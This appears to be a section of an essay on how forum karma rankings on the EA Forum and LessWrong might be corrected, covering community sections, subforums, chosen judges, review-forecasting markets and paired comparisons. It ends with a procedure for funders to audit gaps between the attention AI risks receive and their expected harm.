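In 2022, Nathan Young, who compared karma with the EA Forum's Decade Review, also gave several possible corrections scores out of 10. The scores are his guesses. The last column shows what has happened to each idea.

| Correction | Ease | Closeness to an ideal ranking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give community posts less prominence | 10 | 5 | In use |
| Separate forums for each subject | 0 | 6 to 9 | Tried and closed |
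| Count only about 50 chosen judges | 10 | 7 | Proposal |
| Let readers choose whose votes count | 2 | 8 | Proposal |
| Forecast the next review | 10 | 9 | Tried on LessWrong |

The EA Forum already gave community posts less weight when Young wrote. In February 2023 it moved them from the main list to their own section further down the page and removed comments on them from the list of recent discussions (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023, *"Community" posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*). Only moderators and the forum's facilitators could apply the "Community" label, because the team worried that authors would try to avoid it.

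The team kept the change after a month's test. Lizka's *Design changes and the community section* (2023) reports an overwhelmingly positive response, but calls the section a "bandaid" on deeper problems. Engagement with community posts hadn't fallen significantly relative to other posts, which is surprising given how much less visible they had become. News may have sustained engagement, since the discussion of one TIME article drew 159 comments. A few months later, Lizka thought the section probably had reduced engagement.

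The team hadn't compared randomly chosen groups of users or written down any predictions, so it is hard to say how the change affected what people read. There is much better evidence that users liked the change.

The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as a community post. One user later complained that an article arguing that AI safety was training too many researchers got the label, while a grantmaker's article calling for more of this kind of work did not. If that happens often, the correction hides one side of a debate that funders need to follow.

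In October 2022 the forum also began testing subforums on effective giving, bioethics, software development and forecasting, but it closed them four months later because hardly anyone used them. Users also posted most of the material in them on the front page, and some people didn't know the subforums existed. The whole site had slightly under 10,000 monthly users, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 posted or commented, which may have been too few to sustain separate subforums.

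The failure of subforums as places to talk doesn't show that ranking posts within subjects is a bad idea. The forum replaced them with topic pages and tabs, where readers can see the leading posts on animal welfare, for example, without competition from posts about the community.

One user proposed ordering the front page by each post's rank within its subject. A post about detecting viruses that has 120 karma and ranks first among posts on pandemics would then appear above a community post that has 200 karma but ranks ninth in its category. This method corrects for the size of each subject's audience, but it treats the top-ranked posts on all subjects as equally good. A post with several labels could also get an unfair advantage, depending on how the site combined its ranks.

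A funder can use the same idea without waiting for any forum to change, by reading the top few posts on each risk instead of the top posts overall. This helps the funder choose what to read about each risk, but it doesn't show which risk is most important.

Another option is to hide scores until people have voted. LessWrong has let users do this for themselves with a setting called anti-kibitzing. Hidden scores should reduce herding, but readers lose a useful guide, and voters like the EA Forum moderator can no longer correct a total that looks wrong.

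### Changing who judges, and when

Young's idea of counting only about 50 chosen accounts would be easy to set up. A commenter suggested a version without a central list, in which each reader picks a few people to trust, those people's votes determine whom else to trust, and so on, with less weight at each step. Another team had built a working prototype of something similar for the chat platform Discord. No published test shows that either idea finds better posts.

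Fifty judges also provide less information than their number suggests if they make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c, then n judges are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Fifty judges whose judgments have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.6 independent judges. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 raises that number to 14.5, so choosing judges who work in different places and disagree with one another would help more than adding judges from the same circle.

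The later reviews on both forums disagreed with karma often enough to justify the effort. But LessWrong reviews posts when they are one to two years old, which is too late to inform most grants. Reviewers can also mistake a warning that worked for a false alarm, and marking it down would discourage people from giving future warnings.

LessWrong tried to get the benefit of a review sooner by forecasting its results. When a post reached 100 karma, a bot opened a play-money market on whether it would be one of the review's 50 or so winners. According to the bot's comment under *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the hope was that accurate markets could give authors better incentives than karma does.

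The prices were often inaccurate. Each market opened at 14%, roughly the share of such posts that win. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* points out that anyone could pay 86 units to bet against an obvious loser, such as an April Fools' joke, and collect 100 when the review ended. In many of the markets, nobody had done so. When the play money could still be converted into dollars, correcting a price earned about ten cents.

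Larger prizes could improve the prices, but they wouldn't solve the main problem for a funder. The bot ignored posts with under 100 karma, so the markets couldn't identify valuable posts that voters had overlooked. A site could fix this cheaply by also opening markets on a random sample of low-scoring posts. Even a perfect forecast of the review would reproduce any mistakes the reviewers made.

Votes and rating scales barely distinguish a good post from one that is a thousand times as valuable. Paired comparisons could address this by asking a judge how many times as valuable one item is as another. Comparing the judge's answers can also reveal errors. If the judge says that A is five times as valuable as B, and that B is four times as valuable as C, then A should be 20 times as valuable as C. If the judge compares A and C directly and says 8, at least one of the three ratios must be wrong.

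Comparing every pair is slow because 24 risks form 276 pairs, and the posts that LessWrong users wrote in 2024 form at least 9 million. Comparing each risk with a single reference risk takes 23 questions, plus a few more to check consistency.

In 2022, Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to compare 15 research documents in pairs. The results varied greatly between researchers, and even between one researcher's answers to similar questions. Paired comparisons therefore expose disagreement about value that a list of scores could hide, but they don't remove it.

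The last correction is to ask experts for their judgement before a subject becomes popular. Salganik and colleagues did something similar when they measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see download counts. A funder could have experts rate every risk on a list once a year, whatever was in the news. After a burst of publicity, the same experts could revise their ratings, but only if they named the new facts that had changed their minds.

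This would make it easier to tell information from mere exposure, but it would take a lot of experts' time, and earlier news has already influenced every expert. For AI risks, it is still only a proposal. The Delphi panel rated the risks long after most of them had become well known.

### What a better ranking might be worth

Young tried to estimate the dollar value of improving the forum's ranking. The model assumes that better ranking would encourage people to write useful criticism outside their own field, in time to change how large funders spend. It values such an article at up to roughly $30 million. The median estimated gain was about $9 million, with a 90% interval from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $250 million.

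A commenter pointed out that the modelling software had misread one line of Young's model. Young had entered the value of an article as a range from $0 to $30 million, which the software treats as a bell curve with a median of $15 million. Entering $1 to $30 million instead produces a heavily skewed curve with a median of about $5,500. With this change and a cap on extreme values, the average gain was $8 million, but there was about a 50% chance of almost no gain. Young agreed to correct the model.

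The average is still 40 times the $200,000 a year that Young thought the work would cost. But nearly every number in the model is a guess, and the commenter warned that multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values tends to exaggerate the result. They suggested going through the forum's top articles and counting how many had led to something valuable, which would be much better evidence than either version of the model.

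### How a funder could audit attention gaps

A funder can use the following procedure to find possible mistakes in how people have divided their effort. It uses attention metrics but doesn't require fixing the forum or newspaper they come from.

1. List the risks from a taxonomy such as the MIT repository's 24 categories, not from the news, which would leave out anything that reporters had missed. Ask a few people outside the field what the list lacks, because its categories come from published work.
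2. Have judges rank the risks by expected harm before they see any attention counts. They should estimate the harm both with and without the responses they expect, so that a successful warning doesn't look like a false alarm.
3. Choose an attention metric that suits the decision, such as staff or grants for judging how crowded an area is. Count it using the same definitions of the risks.
4. Compute each risk's attention gap. For example, overreliance's 8th place by concern and 20th by severity in the Delphi study give it a gap of −12.
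5. Spend about 20 hours investigating each of the largest gaps in both directions, along with two or three risks with small gaps. If the small gaps lead to equally good grants, the procedure isn't helping.

The funder should ask different questions depending on the direction of the gap. When a risk gets little attention, the funder needs to know whether companies are working on it privately, whether informed people have looked at it and given up, and whether anyone could use the money. When a risk gets a lot, the public or the press may know something the judges missed. The attention may also be keeping the harm low, in which case cutting support could let it rise again.

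Many large gaps will turn out to be partly error. Two completely unrelated rankings of 24 risks differ by eight places on average, so a gap of eight isn't remarkable. If the errors in the two rankings are independent, the share of the variation in gaps that reflects real differences is:

(average reliability of the two rankings − observed correlation) / (1 − observed correlation)

Suppose the attention counts have a reliability of 0.8, the judges' ranking has a reliability of 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.38. The gap between them then has a reliability of (0.65 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about 0.44. If the funder could remove the errors, a gap of 12 places should shrink to about five, on average. The largest gaps on any list are the most likely to have been widened by errors.

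Even a real gap between attention and expected harm doesn't show that a grant would reduce the harm, because a neglected risk may have no promising projects to fund.

Applicants can also game a measure of neglect. If a funder announces that it will fund the most neglected risks, applicants will describe their work as belonging to a category so narrow that nobody else appears to be in it. The funder should therefore fix the categories before inviting proposals, and judge each proposal by what it would achieve.
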